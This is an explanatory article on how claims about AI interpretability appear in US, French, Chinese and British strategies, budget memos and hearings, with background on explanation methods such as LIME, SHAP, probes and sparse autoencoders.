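# Claims about AI interpretability in government strategies, policy debates and legislation

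## What interpretability means and how a claim about it could affect policy

Interpretability is the study of how a trained AI model produces its outputs. The word also refers to how well people understand this. Governments list interpretability among their research priorities, and companies, campaigners and legislators bring it up when they argue about AI regulation. Some say that nobody understands the models, some say that understanding is improving, and one venture capital firm told lawmakers that recent advances had resolved the problem. It is hard to tell whether any of these claims changed a rule or a budget, because people use the word for two different things and a government can repeat a claim in a strategy document without acting on it.

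### Why a network is hard to understand

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. A network that assesses loan applications, for example, receives each application as a list of numbers. It multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the output to the next layer. The last layer's output is the answer, approve or refuse. The numbers calculated along the way are called activations. Anyone who has the model can print out every weight and activation. Some developers publish their models' weights, and outsiders can run and inspect these open-weight models.

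No person chose the weights. Training adjusts them a little at a time, over a great many examples, until the outputs improve. Developers design that process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that generative AI systems, including his own company's, are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from his colleague Chris Olah.

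In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online companion to their book on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares contrast modern AI with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue also contained a lot of numbers, but its engineers could have explained what each one meant and roughly what would happen if they changed it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an account can be true but at the wrong level to answer a question. A printout of an AI's weights is one such account. Similarly, a lecture on quantum fields would not explain how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds, although the differential does obey quantum physics.

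A network also may not do a task the way a person would. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves, whereas a person would add and carry. Researchers worked out the method only after the network had learned it.

A single neuron, one unit in one layer of a network, is often hard to interpret because many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A popular explanation, called superposition, is that the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern of activity across many neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes this as a hypothesis.

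### One refused loan, two kinds of answer

When a bank's model rejects an application, the applicant wants a reason, and an auditor may want to know what is happening inside the model. Policy texts contain both requests, often under the same name.

The applicant wants explainability, the ability to give a person an understandable reason for an output or decision, whether or not anyone understands the model's internals. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, offer a well-known form of it, such as telling an applicant that their income was £30,000 and that with £45,000 they would have got the loan. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs anyone can see but whose inner working nobody understands, and this sort of reason can be given without understanding that inner working. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions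 With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) applies the idea to credit decisions and describes explanations that come entirely from changing inputs and watching outputs.

The applicant could also get a list of the inputs that counted most against them. Input-attribution methods produce such lists, and two of these methods come up very often.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The weights in that sum are the explanation. They describe the model's behaviour only for applications close to this one, and if the model behaves erratically even there, a short list of weights may not describe it faithfully.

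*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose a model gives the average applicant a 60% chance of approval and a particular applicant 35%. SHAP might divide the 25-point gap into minus 20 for income, minus 10 for the account balance and plus 5 for a long spell in the same job. It calculates these scores by revealing the inputs to the model one at a time, measuring how much the prediction changes at each step, and averaging over every possible order. The scores always add up to the gap. The number of combinations grows so quickly with the number of inputs that users usually rely on approximations.

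Both are post hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method explains an output after the model has produced it. They can be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a text classifier, which separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, relied on words like "Posting" and "Host" that have no bearing on religion. The classifier was therefore untrustworthy, which could not be seen from its accuracy alone.

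But people read more into such explanations than they contain. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank suggests that she raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year, save it, and apply again at 34. By then her age and income will also have changed, and with a complex model there is no guarantee that the advice will still hold. Different attribution methods can also give quite different explanations of the same prediction, as Barez and colleagues point out. Even a perfect list of the inputs that mattered would not describe the computation that connects them to the refusal.

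Mechanistic interpretability is the study of that computation. It explains a network's behaviour from its internal parts, its weights and activations. For the refused loan, a researcher would trace which internal signals the application sets off and how they combine, and test whether altering one of them changes the answer. Sharkey and colleagues describe the difference as one between asking why a model made a particular decision and asking how it solves a whole class of problems.

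A probe is one of the simpler interpretability tools. Researchers record a model's activations on many applications and train a small second model to predict some property, such as the applicant's race, from those activations. If the second model succeeds, the activations contain that information. But the original model may not use it, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations.

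In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), who work at the Bank of England but write in their own names, tested language models on mortgage applications. They invented 1,500 pairs of applications that matched on everything relevant to credit and differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or of white Americans. Google's open-weight model Gemma-3 treated the two groups alike. But the average difference between its internal representations of the two groups grew through nearly all the layers, and when the researchers added an amplified version of that difference back in at sensitive layers, they could reverse almost all of the decisions they were testing. This worked mainly in one direction, and in another model, Qwen2.5, it worked mainly in the opposite direction. An attribution list for these applications would probably have given the name a weight near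 zero, which would have been an accurate description of the outputs.

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) did find bias in the models' outputs. Several open models from 2024 gave otherwise identical applicants different loan recommendations depending on race. Adjusting the activations reduced the gap by a third on average. The simplest test stated the applicant's race outright, while Tripathy and Buckmann only hinted at it through names, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. Neither study describes normal banking, because lenders do not usually let a language model decide on loans. Mechanistic interpretability is also "not yet widely adopted" in finance, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat, 2025).

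Sparse autoencoders are more ambitious than probes, because the researcher need not know in advance what to look for. The method splits a model's activations into a larger number of more readable parts, called features. Researchers train a small extra network to rebuild each set of activations from a large dictionary of features. The training minimises the rebuilding error plus a constant times the total strength of the features in use, which penalises using many at once. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found one feature that responded only to apostrophes. When they removed it, the model became less likely to put an "s" next, as one would expect of an apostrophe feature.

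The rebuilt activations lose some information, though. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced real activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with ones rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then did about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Tripathy and Buckmann also tried sparse autoencoders on their mortgage model, but could not tie the racial signal to particular features.

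So a bank could give every rejected applicant a list of reasons while knowing almost nothing about its model's mechanism. A researcher could also map part of that mechanism in detail and still be unable to tell an applicant why they were rejected.

### Three kinds of claim

Claims about interpretability in policy debates come in three kinds: that people do not understand the models (opacity claims), that understanding is improving (progress claims), and that the problem is solved (solution claims).

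AI models can remain opaque even as researchers make progress in understanding them. In a 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", but also that researchers could now trace a model's reasoning, which they could not do a year earlier. His figures show how both can be true. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei believed that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more.

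A solution claim contradicts the opacity claim. In 2023, for example, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that recent advancements "have resolved this issue", which Sharkey and colleagues call false. Whether such a claim is true depends on which problem the speaker means. A software vendor who claims to have "opened the black box" may be selling SHAP scores, in which case the claim is partly true for the applicant and wrong for the auditor.

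### Four levels of influence

To judge whether a claim affected policy, it helps to separate four levels. The example for all four is an invented country that is drafting a law on credit models.

At the lowest level of influence, someone only mentions the claim. For example, the finance ministry's AI strategy says in its introduction that scientists do not fully understand modern models, but nothing later in the document depends on this. The text is enough to show that the claim was mentioned, but it shows very little about whether the claim affected policy.

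At the next level, the claim serves as a reason for the policy. The minister tells parliament that a human officer must review every refusal because nobody can explain how the models arrive at them. Evidence of this has to come from the decision-maker, in a speech, an explanatory memorandum or a reply to a consultation, because a lobbyist's letter shows only what the lobbyist wanted. Even the minister's statement is not conclusive, since politicians can find reasons afterwards for things they had already promised.

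A claim reaches the third level when the government builds it into what it requires or funds. Section 4 of the new law obliges banks to examine a model's activations for information about race, and the budget sets aside 20 million for research into how to do it. To tell whether a claim has reached this level, one has to read the operative clause, the part of a law or plan that requires, forbids or funds something, and not just the preamble. If section 4 instead required only "appropriate testing", a bank could comply with behavioural testing, which judges a model by what it does on chosen inputs without looking inside. The clause would then not require interpretability, even if the preamble discussed it. For funding, one also has to check what the government spent the money on.

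The claim reaches the fourth level, decisive, if the decision would have gone differently without it. Suppose an early draft of a law banned every credit model whose mechanism the bank could not describe. A software firm testifies that its tools have solved the problem, and the committee deletes the ban. If the committee would otherwise have kept it, the testimony was decisive. The finished law does not mention interpretability, so a claim can be decisive without passing through the third level, and a search of statute books would miss it.

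The order of events doesn't show whether the testimony defeated the ban. The banks' association may already have lined up a majority against it because of the cost, in which case the ban would have failed without the testimony. To tell, one would need to know what the committee would have done otherwise, and nobody can rerun its decision to find out. Cook and Kazinnik could make this kind of comparison because a fixed model, run without randomness, always gives the same output for the same input. They could change the applicant's race, run the model again and attribute the whole difference to that change.

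Drafts from before and after the testimony can help show whether the claim influenced policy, as can internal memos and members' advance statements about what their votes depended on. A similar committee elsewhere that never heard the claim is a decent but imperfect comparison. Without such evidence, one can conclude only that the claim reached the level of influence the documents support, and that any further effect is unknown.

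A claim that models can't be explained can affect policy too. For example, a regulator might reject a lending model it would otherwise license because nobody can explain the model's decisions. Amodei says in an essay that something like this already happens with mortgages, where a legal duty to explain decisions keeps opaque models out of use. Limited understanding can also be a reason not to regulate. In the same essay, Amodei opposes any legal duty to inspect models' internals for now, arguing that the methods are so undeveloped that it isn't clear what a law should require companies to do.

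## US federal AI strategy documents, 2016 to 2026

Interpretability has appeared under various names in US federal AI strategy for a decade. Most of the documents come from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, or from the National Science and Technology Council, through which federal departments coordinate their research. The longest-running is the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, a list of research priorities for federal agencies. The Obama administration published the first edition in 2016, the Trump administration updated it in 2019, and the Biden administration updated it again in 2023. The think tank ITIF wrote in *Comments to OSTP and NITRD on Development of a National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the plan "has always reflected the priorities of the administration".

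In 2016, officials mainly wanted users to understand a system's results. By 2025, they were worried about the inner workings of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The documents also differ a lot in legal force. Only one, a 2020 executive order, required agencies to use AI that people can understand.

### Explanations for users, 2016 to 2020

The National Science and Technology Council discussed explanation under several of the seven strategies in its 2016 *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, but mainly under Strategy 4, on safety and security. There it called explainability a key research challenge because many algorithms, including those based on deep learning (training many-layered neural networks), were "opaque to users". It gave the example of medicine, where a doctor needs an explanation to justify a diagnosis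 or a course of treatment.

The council also said that decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, come with a built-in explanation but are generally less accurate than opaque methods. It therefore wanted researchers to develop systems that could explain their results to users.

In Strategy 3, on ethics and law, the council gave a different reason for making a system's decision-making easy to interpret, which is that people could then examine it for bias. In the refused-loan example, this is closer to what the auditor wants than what the applicant wants. But the council did not separate the two requests. It used "explainable", "transparent" and "interpretable" more or less interchangeably, and a researcher could have answered its call with either a readable list of reasons or an account of the network's computation.

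The passage closest to today's interpretability research is under Strategy 1, on long-term investment. The council wrote that the field needed theoretical work on why machine learning often performs well in practice. This passage is about the methods in general, and a good theory of why training works would not necessarily explain what a particular trained model is doing.

The plan required little of anyone. In the covering letter, two officials explained that it did not define research agendas for individual agencies, which would keep pursuing their own priorities within their own budgets. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the council did not say how much of any future spending should go to explainability. The plan's two formal recommendations were to develop a framework for carrying it out and to study the research workforce.

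The Trump administration's June 2019 update kept the seven strategies, added an eighth on partnerships with industry, and reprinted the 2016 text beneath new material. The new material on safety dealt largely with attacks, such as inputs altered to fool a model or poisoned training data. The opacity claim therefore remained unchanged after the change of government, but this is weak evidence that the new officials cared about it, since keeping an old passage takes little effort.

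In December 2020 President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*. It required agencies to follow nine principles when they designed, bought or used AI. One principle, "Understandable", required agencies to ensure that the operations and outcomes of their AI applications were "sufficiently understandable" to subject matter experts, users and others, as appropriate. The order also required agencies to inventory their AI uses and to correct or retire applications that did not comply.

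This clause is operative, and its wording covers both what an auditor would need to understand ("operations") and what an applicant would ("outcomes"). The order does not define "sufficiently", so an agency could plausibly comply with clear documentation, behavioural testing and a table of SHAP scores. It does not require anyone to study a model's weights or activations. It also exempts defence and national security systems, the uses that most worried the White House in 2025.

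### Notice and teamwork, 2022 and 2023

Under President Biden, attention moved to the people affected by automated decisions. In October 2022 OSTP published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which has five principles for automated systems that could affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services. Under one of them, "Notice and Explanation", people should know when such a system is in use and understand how and why it contributed to an outcome that affects them.

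OSTP's reason was that people cannot contest a decision if they don't know how it was made. One of its examples was an older client with disabilities who had lost Medicaid-funded home care. The client's lawyer could not find out why until a witness revealed in court that the state had adopted a new algorithm to decide eligibility. Notice of the algorithm would have helped this client a great deal, even if nobody had understood its internals any better.

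The Blueprint's technical companion went much further, calling for explanations that accurately reflect the factors that led to the decision. In high-stakes settings, such as criminal justice, it said developers should use only fully transparent models, whose behaviour people can explain in advance, instead of interpreting decisions afterwards. A bank that applied this standard to lending could not meet it by attaching LIME or SHAP to a neural network, because both are post hoc methods, and would probably have to give up the neural network.

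The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights makes the most demanding recommendations of any document in the series. But OSTP stated at the front that the Blueprint was non-binding and did not constitute government policy, so no agency or company had to follow them.

The Biden administration's May 2023 update of the R&D plan added a ninth strategy, on international cooperation. The plan treated explanation mostly as part of human-AI teaming, under Strategy 2. The open questions included what makes a team of people and AI systems successful, how to measure its performance, and how to reduce the risk that people misuse the system. On this view, a good explanation helps a person judge when to rely on the system. Researchers can study that by giving people explanations and watching what they do, without working out how the system works internally. The strategy on safety emphasised testing, validating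 and verifying systems.

### The Action Plan of July 2025

President Trump returned to office in January 2025, rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI and ordered a new plan. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that July. Its signatories were OSTP director Michael Kratsios; David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. They presented AI as a race for global dominance and put removing "red tape" first.

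The plan has a section on interpretability on page 9, titled "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs", which is one of 15 sections in the first of the plan's three parts. The section's full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), begins with the claim that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood."

The argument is that technologists know in general how large language models work, but often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output. This can make a system's behaviour hard to predict, which can make it hard to use advanced AI in defence, national security or other areas where lives are at stake. The conclusion is that breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness would let the United States make fuller use of AI in high-stakes national security work.

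The step from explaining to predicting is the weakest. People can predict many things they cannot explain, and extensive behavioural testing may make a model predictable enough for some jobs. The White House seems to have accepted at least part of this, because the next section of the plan calls for better evaluations of AI systems' performance and reliability. The case for looking inside a model is strongest for situations that nobody can test in advance, which are common in war. The 2016 plan had already listed environments too complex to test exhaustively as one reason AI safety is hard. The White House did not spell out this argument in 2025, though it would have made the section more convincing.

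Three recommended actions follow.

America's AI Action Plan (July 2025) recommends that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, lead a technology development programme on interpretability, AI control systems and robustness against attack. DARPA would work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research.

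The Action Plan also says the government should prioritise fundamental advances in the same three areas in the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan. It names no agency for this, but an earlier section assigns OSTP to lead the new R&D plan.

The last item recommends that the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, together with CAISI, NSF and academic partners, coordinate a "hackathon initiative". Researchers from American universities would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security vulnerabilities. The item does not explain how to test a system for transparency, and participants could do much of the work without examining a model's internals.

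None of the three recommendations comes with funding or a deadline. The White House described the whole plan as policy recommendations that the administration could deliver. The opacity claim clearly reaches the second of the four levels of influence, because the decision-makers themselves gave it as their reason. It only partly reaches the third. The plan recommends that a named agency start an interpretability programme, which no earlier document in the series had done, but it does not fund the programme. The section on budgets covers whether anyone did.

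The plan also contains no requests or requirements for AI companies on interpretability. In 2020 and 2022, officials responded to concerns about opaque systems by writing duties or principles for the people who use them. In 2025, officials concluded that the government should fund research so that it could use the systems more.

The plan's support for open-weight models may also help interpretability researchers, though that part of the plan doesn't mention interpretability. The White House wanted to encourage these models partly because academic research often depends on access to a model's weights. The mechanistic methods in the previous section, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, all need that access.

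### The plan that has not appeared

As of early December 2026, OSTP does not appear to have published the new R&D Strategic Plan. Work on it began before the Action Plan. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, collected public comments from April 29 to May 29, 2025, on how to rewrite the Biden administration's plan (*90 FR 17835*, 2025). It expected the new plan to cover the next three to five years.

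In January 2026 congressional staff still described the plan as something the White House had recommended, and the only progress they reported was the request for comments. In August Alina Maria Stan, a journalist at The Next Web, wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026) that OSTP "still owes" an AI plan. The White House website's list of recent OSTP releases, which runs from late May to the end of October 2026, does not include a new R&D plan.

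So the promise to prioritise interpretability in that plan is still unfulfilled. It was the only one of the three actions that OSTP could have completed by writing alone.

### The House hearing of January 2026

On January 14, 2026, the Research and Technology Subcommittee of the House Science Committee held a hearing on the Action Plan, with Kratsios as the only witness. The briefing paper for members, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), poses five questions. They ask:

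- which recommendations within the committee's remit matter most
- what could get in the way of carrying them out
- how Congress can support them
- what further legislation would complement the plan
- how OSTP is coordinating the agencies

None of the five is specifically about interpretability. The background pages cover it in one sentence, which defines it as "understanding how AI systems work" and describes the plan as advising CAISI, NSF and DARPA to prioritise it. This is a looser commitment than the original, in which DARPA was to launch and lead a programme.

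The staff cited action on several other recommendations. NSF had offered up to $100 million for a network of laboratories that scientists can operate remotely, and had agreed to put $75 million into a project to build open AI models for science. The staff reported nothing similar for interpretability. They also listed CAISI's official tasks, which mostly involve evaluations, standards and contact with industry. The list does not include interpretability research, although the Action Plan had given CAISI a role in it.

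In his testimony, Kratsios summarized the plan as three priorities, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026): removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. Research into how models work was not one of them. But the committee meant to use the hearing to prepare for renewing the National AI Initiative Act, the 2020 law that directs much of the government's civilian AI research, and Congress could write the Action Plan's recommendations into that law.

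The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, also checked the plan's 103 recommendations against the public record up to August 27, 2026. It found that seven had produced a completed public output, 54 were partly implemented and nine were in progress. It could not verify the other 33. Its published account describes in some detail CAISI's external evaluations of several Chinese models, which produced visible results within a year, but does not discuss the interpretability section.

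### Later orders and budget memos

On the day the Action Plan appeared, President Trump signed three executive orders covering government purchases of language models, AI exports and permits for data centres. The order on purchases is the most relevant to interpretability, because it requires the models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The House committee's staff noted that developers may show neutrality by releasing information about a model, such as its evaluations. A developer can therefore comply without anyone examining the model's internals.

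Later orders on the White House's AI page, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, include ones on childhood cancer, AI for science, a national framework for AI policy, and "Advanced AI Innovation and Security" (June 2026). None of their titles mentions interpretability, and neither does the Wilson Center's account of the administration's orders. This is fairly weak evidence that the orders themselves don't mention it, since a summary could easily omit a single clause in a long order.

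The annual R&D priorities memos, which the White House sends to federal agencies before they finish their budget requests, are more informative. *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025) came out in September 2025, two months after the Action Plan. Russell Vought heads the White House budget office, so the memo was more closely tied to funding than any strategy. The memo listed "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" among its areas of emphasis for fundamental AI research, alongside new architectures, data-efficient techniques and security (The White House, 2025).

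Ten months later, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), the memo for fiscal year 2028, no longer mentions interpretability. Its discussion of AI is mostly about using AI in science, especially through the Genesis Mission, a programme that aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Kratsios and Vought write that the mission has this focus because the alternative was "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant".

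That may be why interpretability dropped out, since AI companies such as Anthropic do much of this research themselves. But Kratsios and Vought do not say which subfields they had in mind. The council that wrote the 2016 plan started from almost the same principle, that federal money should go where industry is unlikely to invest, and made explainability a priority. Whether the principle favors funding interpretability also depends on how much of the research companies will do and whether they will share it.

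Agencies could still support interpretability research, although the 2028 memo no longer mentions it by name. Kratsios and Vought ask agencies to support foundational work in computer science, statistics and the foundations of data science, and interpretability could fit under any of these. They make a firmer demand elsewhere in the memo, requiring every agency with a research budget of at least $3 billion to submit an action plan within 90 days on matters such as faster grants and better use of prizes.

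The 2028 memo was an annex to a longer report on the future of American science. The White House's summary of that report, *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026), treats AI mainly as a tool for scientists and likewise does not mention interpretability.

The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (August 2026) makes "AI and autonomy" one of three priority areas for battlefield dominance. The Action Plan had justified interpretability research by its value for national security, but in setting out this priority the White House wrote of gaining a competitive advantage and did not repeat the concern that poorly understood models are hard to use in defence. An appendix divides AI and autonomy into 12 subfields, and Stan reports that the list starts with perception, planning and robotics.

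| Document | Wording | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| R&D plan, 2016 | Many algorithms are "opaque to users"; systems should explain their results | A research priority; agencies keep their own agendas |
| R&D plan, 2019 | Repeats the 2016 passage | As in 2016 |
| Executive Order 13960, 2020 | Operations and outcomes must be "sufficiently understandable" | Binding on agencies' own AI, except in defence and national security |
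| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, 2022 | Notice and explanation for affected people | None |
| R&D plan, 2023 | Explanation as part of human-AI teaming | A research priority |
| Action Plan, 2025 | Inner workings are "poorly understood" | Three recommended actions, without sums or deadlines |
| R&D memo for 2027 | "Interpretability, controllability, and steerability" | An area of emphasis for budget requests |
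| R&D memo for 2028 | No mention | None |

### Attention, money and causes

Before 2025, federal AI strategy documents usually used the words "explainable", "transparent" and "understandable", and the person who needed to understand was typically a doctor, an official or a citizen. The Action Plan used "interpretability" in a heading and described technologists as the people who lacked understanding. Officials had clearly adopted the way AI researchers talk about large models.

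The documents also show roughly how much attention interpretability received. A separate section in a national plan indicates more attention than a sentence in a committee's briefing paper. Interpretability appears in the 2027 memo but not the 2028 memo, which suggests that attention faded, or at least moved to AI for science. This measure is imprecise because a subject can stay in a document out of habit, as explainability may have done in 2019.

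The strategy documents are much weaker evidence of funding for interpretability research. At a Senate hearing on the Action Plan in September 2025, printed as the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), Senator Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat, complained that the administration had cancelled over $800 million in NSF grants. She told Kratsios that fine words about AI "mean nothing" if the government is undercutting its researchers. NSF is one of the agencies the Action Plan relied on for interpretability work. Baldwin's figure covers grants in every field, so it does not show that interpretability research lost funding, but a reader of the Action Plan alone would not know that NSF was cutting grants. An agency may also keep funding interpretability for years after the word has disappeared from White House memos.

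It is even harder to establish why the strategies included these passages. Federal work on explainable AI began before the 2016 plan. DARPA invited proposals for a large programme on the subject in August 2016, two months before the plan came out, so the plan may have recorded an interest that already existed. The 2025 passage also has several possible origins. The White House received more than 10,000 public comments while preparing the Action Plan, and some of them asked for interpretability research. The later section on consultation records compares the comments with the final text. Officials may equally have taken the idea from the Pentagon, from AI companies or from their own reading. The plan gives an argument for the research but not the source of the idea.

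## National AI strategies outside the United States

DARPA's 2016 call for research on explainable AI also influenced policy advice in France. Cédric Villani's *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* urged the French government in March 2018 to support the same kind of research. The prime minister had asked Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, for a national AI strategy six months earlier.

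China and the United Kingdom also addressed interpretability, for different reasons. Chinese officials came to treat poor explainability as a safety risk. The British government gave its regulators a principle about explanation but left the subject out of its next major AI plan.

### France: opening the black box

Villani's chapter on ethics begins with a section called "Opening the 'Black Box'". He writes that it is often very hard to explain an AI system's decisions in a way that an average person can understand, and that people do not understand the system's internal operations very well. Villani treats these as one problem, although in the refused-loan example the first is the applicant's problem and the second is the auditor's.

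He writes that a deep network that classifies images typically has hundreds of thousands or even millions of weights, so it is almost impossible to follow the path from an image to the final decision. But the explanation he says is missing is an intelligible description of each result and, in particular, of the features of the case that led to it. LIME and SHAP try to provide such descriptions. He adds that an explanation matters much more for a loan than for a single image. In his view, society cannot accept unexplained decisions about credit, jobs, housing, justice or health, because they are difficult to justify.

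Villani mainly wanted the people affected by algorithmic decisions to be given reasons for them, and his proposal for audits is consistent with that aim. He wanted a body of experts that could check algorithms, for example in a court case. To find out whether a recruitment website treats women fairly, the auditors would test its behaviour by submitting a very large number of CVs from men and women with the same career paths, then comparing the interviews and salaries offered. Villani notes that examining the source code is not always necessary, useful or even possible.

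He also points out that companies are reluctant to show outsiders a system they have spent a lot of money on. Better interpretability methods would not help an auditor if the company refuses to give them access.

His other proposal was that France invest in the DARPA programme's three lines of research: models that are easier to understand, clearer user interfaces, and the psychology of what makes an explanation satisfying. Only the first is about the model itself, and its aim was to build new models, whereas mechanistic interpretability researchers mostly analyse the internals of existing networks.

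Villani called the need urgent and asked for "massive investment", but he did not propose a sum or say which ministry should pay. He gave figures only for the United States, where DARPA had chosen 13 projects and Oregon State University had received €5.2 million over three years for work by eight researchers.

The English edition of the Villani report often uses "accountability" where the text is clearly about explaining decisions, so a search for "interpretability" would miss most of the argument.

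### China: a research goal becomes a safety risk

In 2017, China's State Council issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which set goals up to 2030, including making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by that year. In a passage on basic research, the council wrote that advanced machine learning theory should lead to AI "with high interpretative and strong generalization capabilities".

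The translation is awkward. The Chinese term, *kejieshixing*, is the usual word for both interpretability and explainability, so the council meant AI that people can interpret. The council did not say who should be able to interpret the AI or whether they would need to understand its internals.

The phrase appears next to passages on brain-inspired and quantum computing, and the council seems to have thought of interpretability as one feature of better AI. A box of more detailed research topics includes learning from small samples and learning while protecting privacy, but not interpretability. In this passage, the council does not assign the goal to a ministry or give it separate funding or a deadline. The council set a much more precise goal for industry, which was a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030. The council's opening account of AI's risks covers employment,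 privacy and international relations, among other things, but not systems that nobody understands.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists "Risks of explainability" first among the risks from models and algorithms, ahead of bias, attacks and false outputs. The framework comes from TC260, a national committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI and works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator.

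TC260 argued that the "black-box or grey-box" workings of deep learning make outputs unpredictable and impossible to trace, so that if something goes wrong, it is hard to correct the system quickly or establish who is responsible. The White House made a similar argument ten months later, but it was worried about using such systems in defence.

TC260's proposed remedy calls for a fuller account of a model's internal workings than Villani's. TC260 says that developers and others should keep improving explainability so that they can clearly explain a system's "internal structure, reasoning logic, technical interfaces, and output results", and that the explanation should accurately reflect how the system produces its results. Read literally, this standard would rule out relying on SHAP scores alone.

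But a company could read it less literally. "Internal structure" might mean a diagram of the network's layers, and "technical interfaces" belong in ordinary product documentation. TC260's guidelines for particular groups also suggest a looser reading. The ten guidelines for developers deal with topics such as data security, version control and bias, and several are about testing. None covers explaining how a model works. Companies that provide AI services should "prepare explanatory plans" for decisions with a significant impact, which again sounds like giving users reasons.

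The framework also includes a short item calling for research on transparency, trustworthiness and error correction in AI decision-making. TC260 expected contributions from machine learning theory, training methods and human-computer interaction. That scope is broad enough to include both mechanistic interpretability and the design of better screens that explain AI decisions to users. TC260 did not say who would organise or fund the research.

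### The 2025 revision of the Chinese framework

TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on September 15, 2025, two months after the American Action Plan. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes the main changes in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. TC260 kept the overall structure, added a category for wider social and environmental harms, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies, and introduced five risk levels.

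Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework still includes explainability. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists it among the technical measures, along with adversarial training, watermarks and kill switches.

But interpretability does not seem to have become more important. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies three substantive changes: more attention to open-weight models, to jobs and other social effects, and to catastrophic risks, including the loss of human control over advanced AI. To counter loss of control, it describes "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. An operator can use these controls without knowing how the system works, although that knowledge could help them decide when to do so.

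The new risk levels depend on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. How well anyone understands the system is not a factor, so a bank could not lower its lending model's risk level by working out how the model produces its results.

None of these three accounts mentions a new demand to study model internals. This is fairly weak evidence that no such demand was made, but a change as visible as the one in the American text would probably have attracted some comment.

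Neither version of the framework is binding. That matters less in China than it would elsewhere because, as Sheehan and Singer explain, Chinese officials tend to turn such guidance into technical standards and rules quickly. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Sheehan and Singer mention no similar standard for explainability. A later section covers existing explanation duties under the laws of China, the EU and South Korea.

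### The United Kingdom: from explanation to evaluation

In a 2023 white paper, the British government set out five principles for AI, including "appropriate transparency and explainability". According to *Principle 2 Appropriate Transparency and Explainability*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, this means that the people who use a system should understand how it makes decisions, including its algorithmic logic, and how others may use its outputs.

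This principle mainly concerns giving users reasons. "Algorithmic logic" could mean more, but a sentence or two about the factors a lender considers would probably satisfy most readers. The word "appropriate" is also open to wide interpretation, much like "sufficiently" in the American executive order of 2020. Mishcon de Reya mention one possible reason to limit transparency, which is that some kinds may weaken security. The government asked existing regulators to apply the principles in their own fields and did not put them into law.

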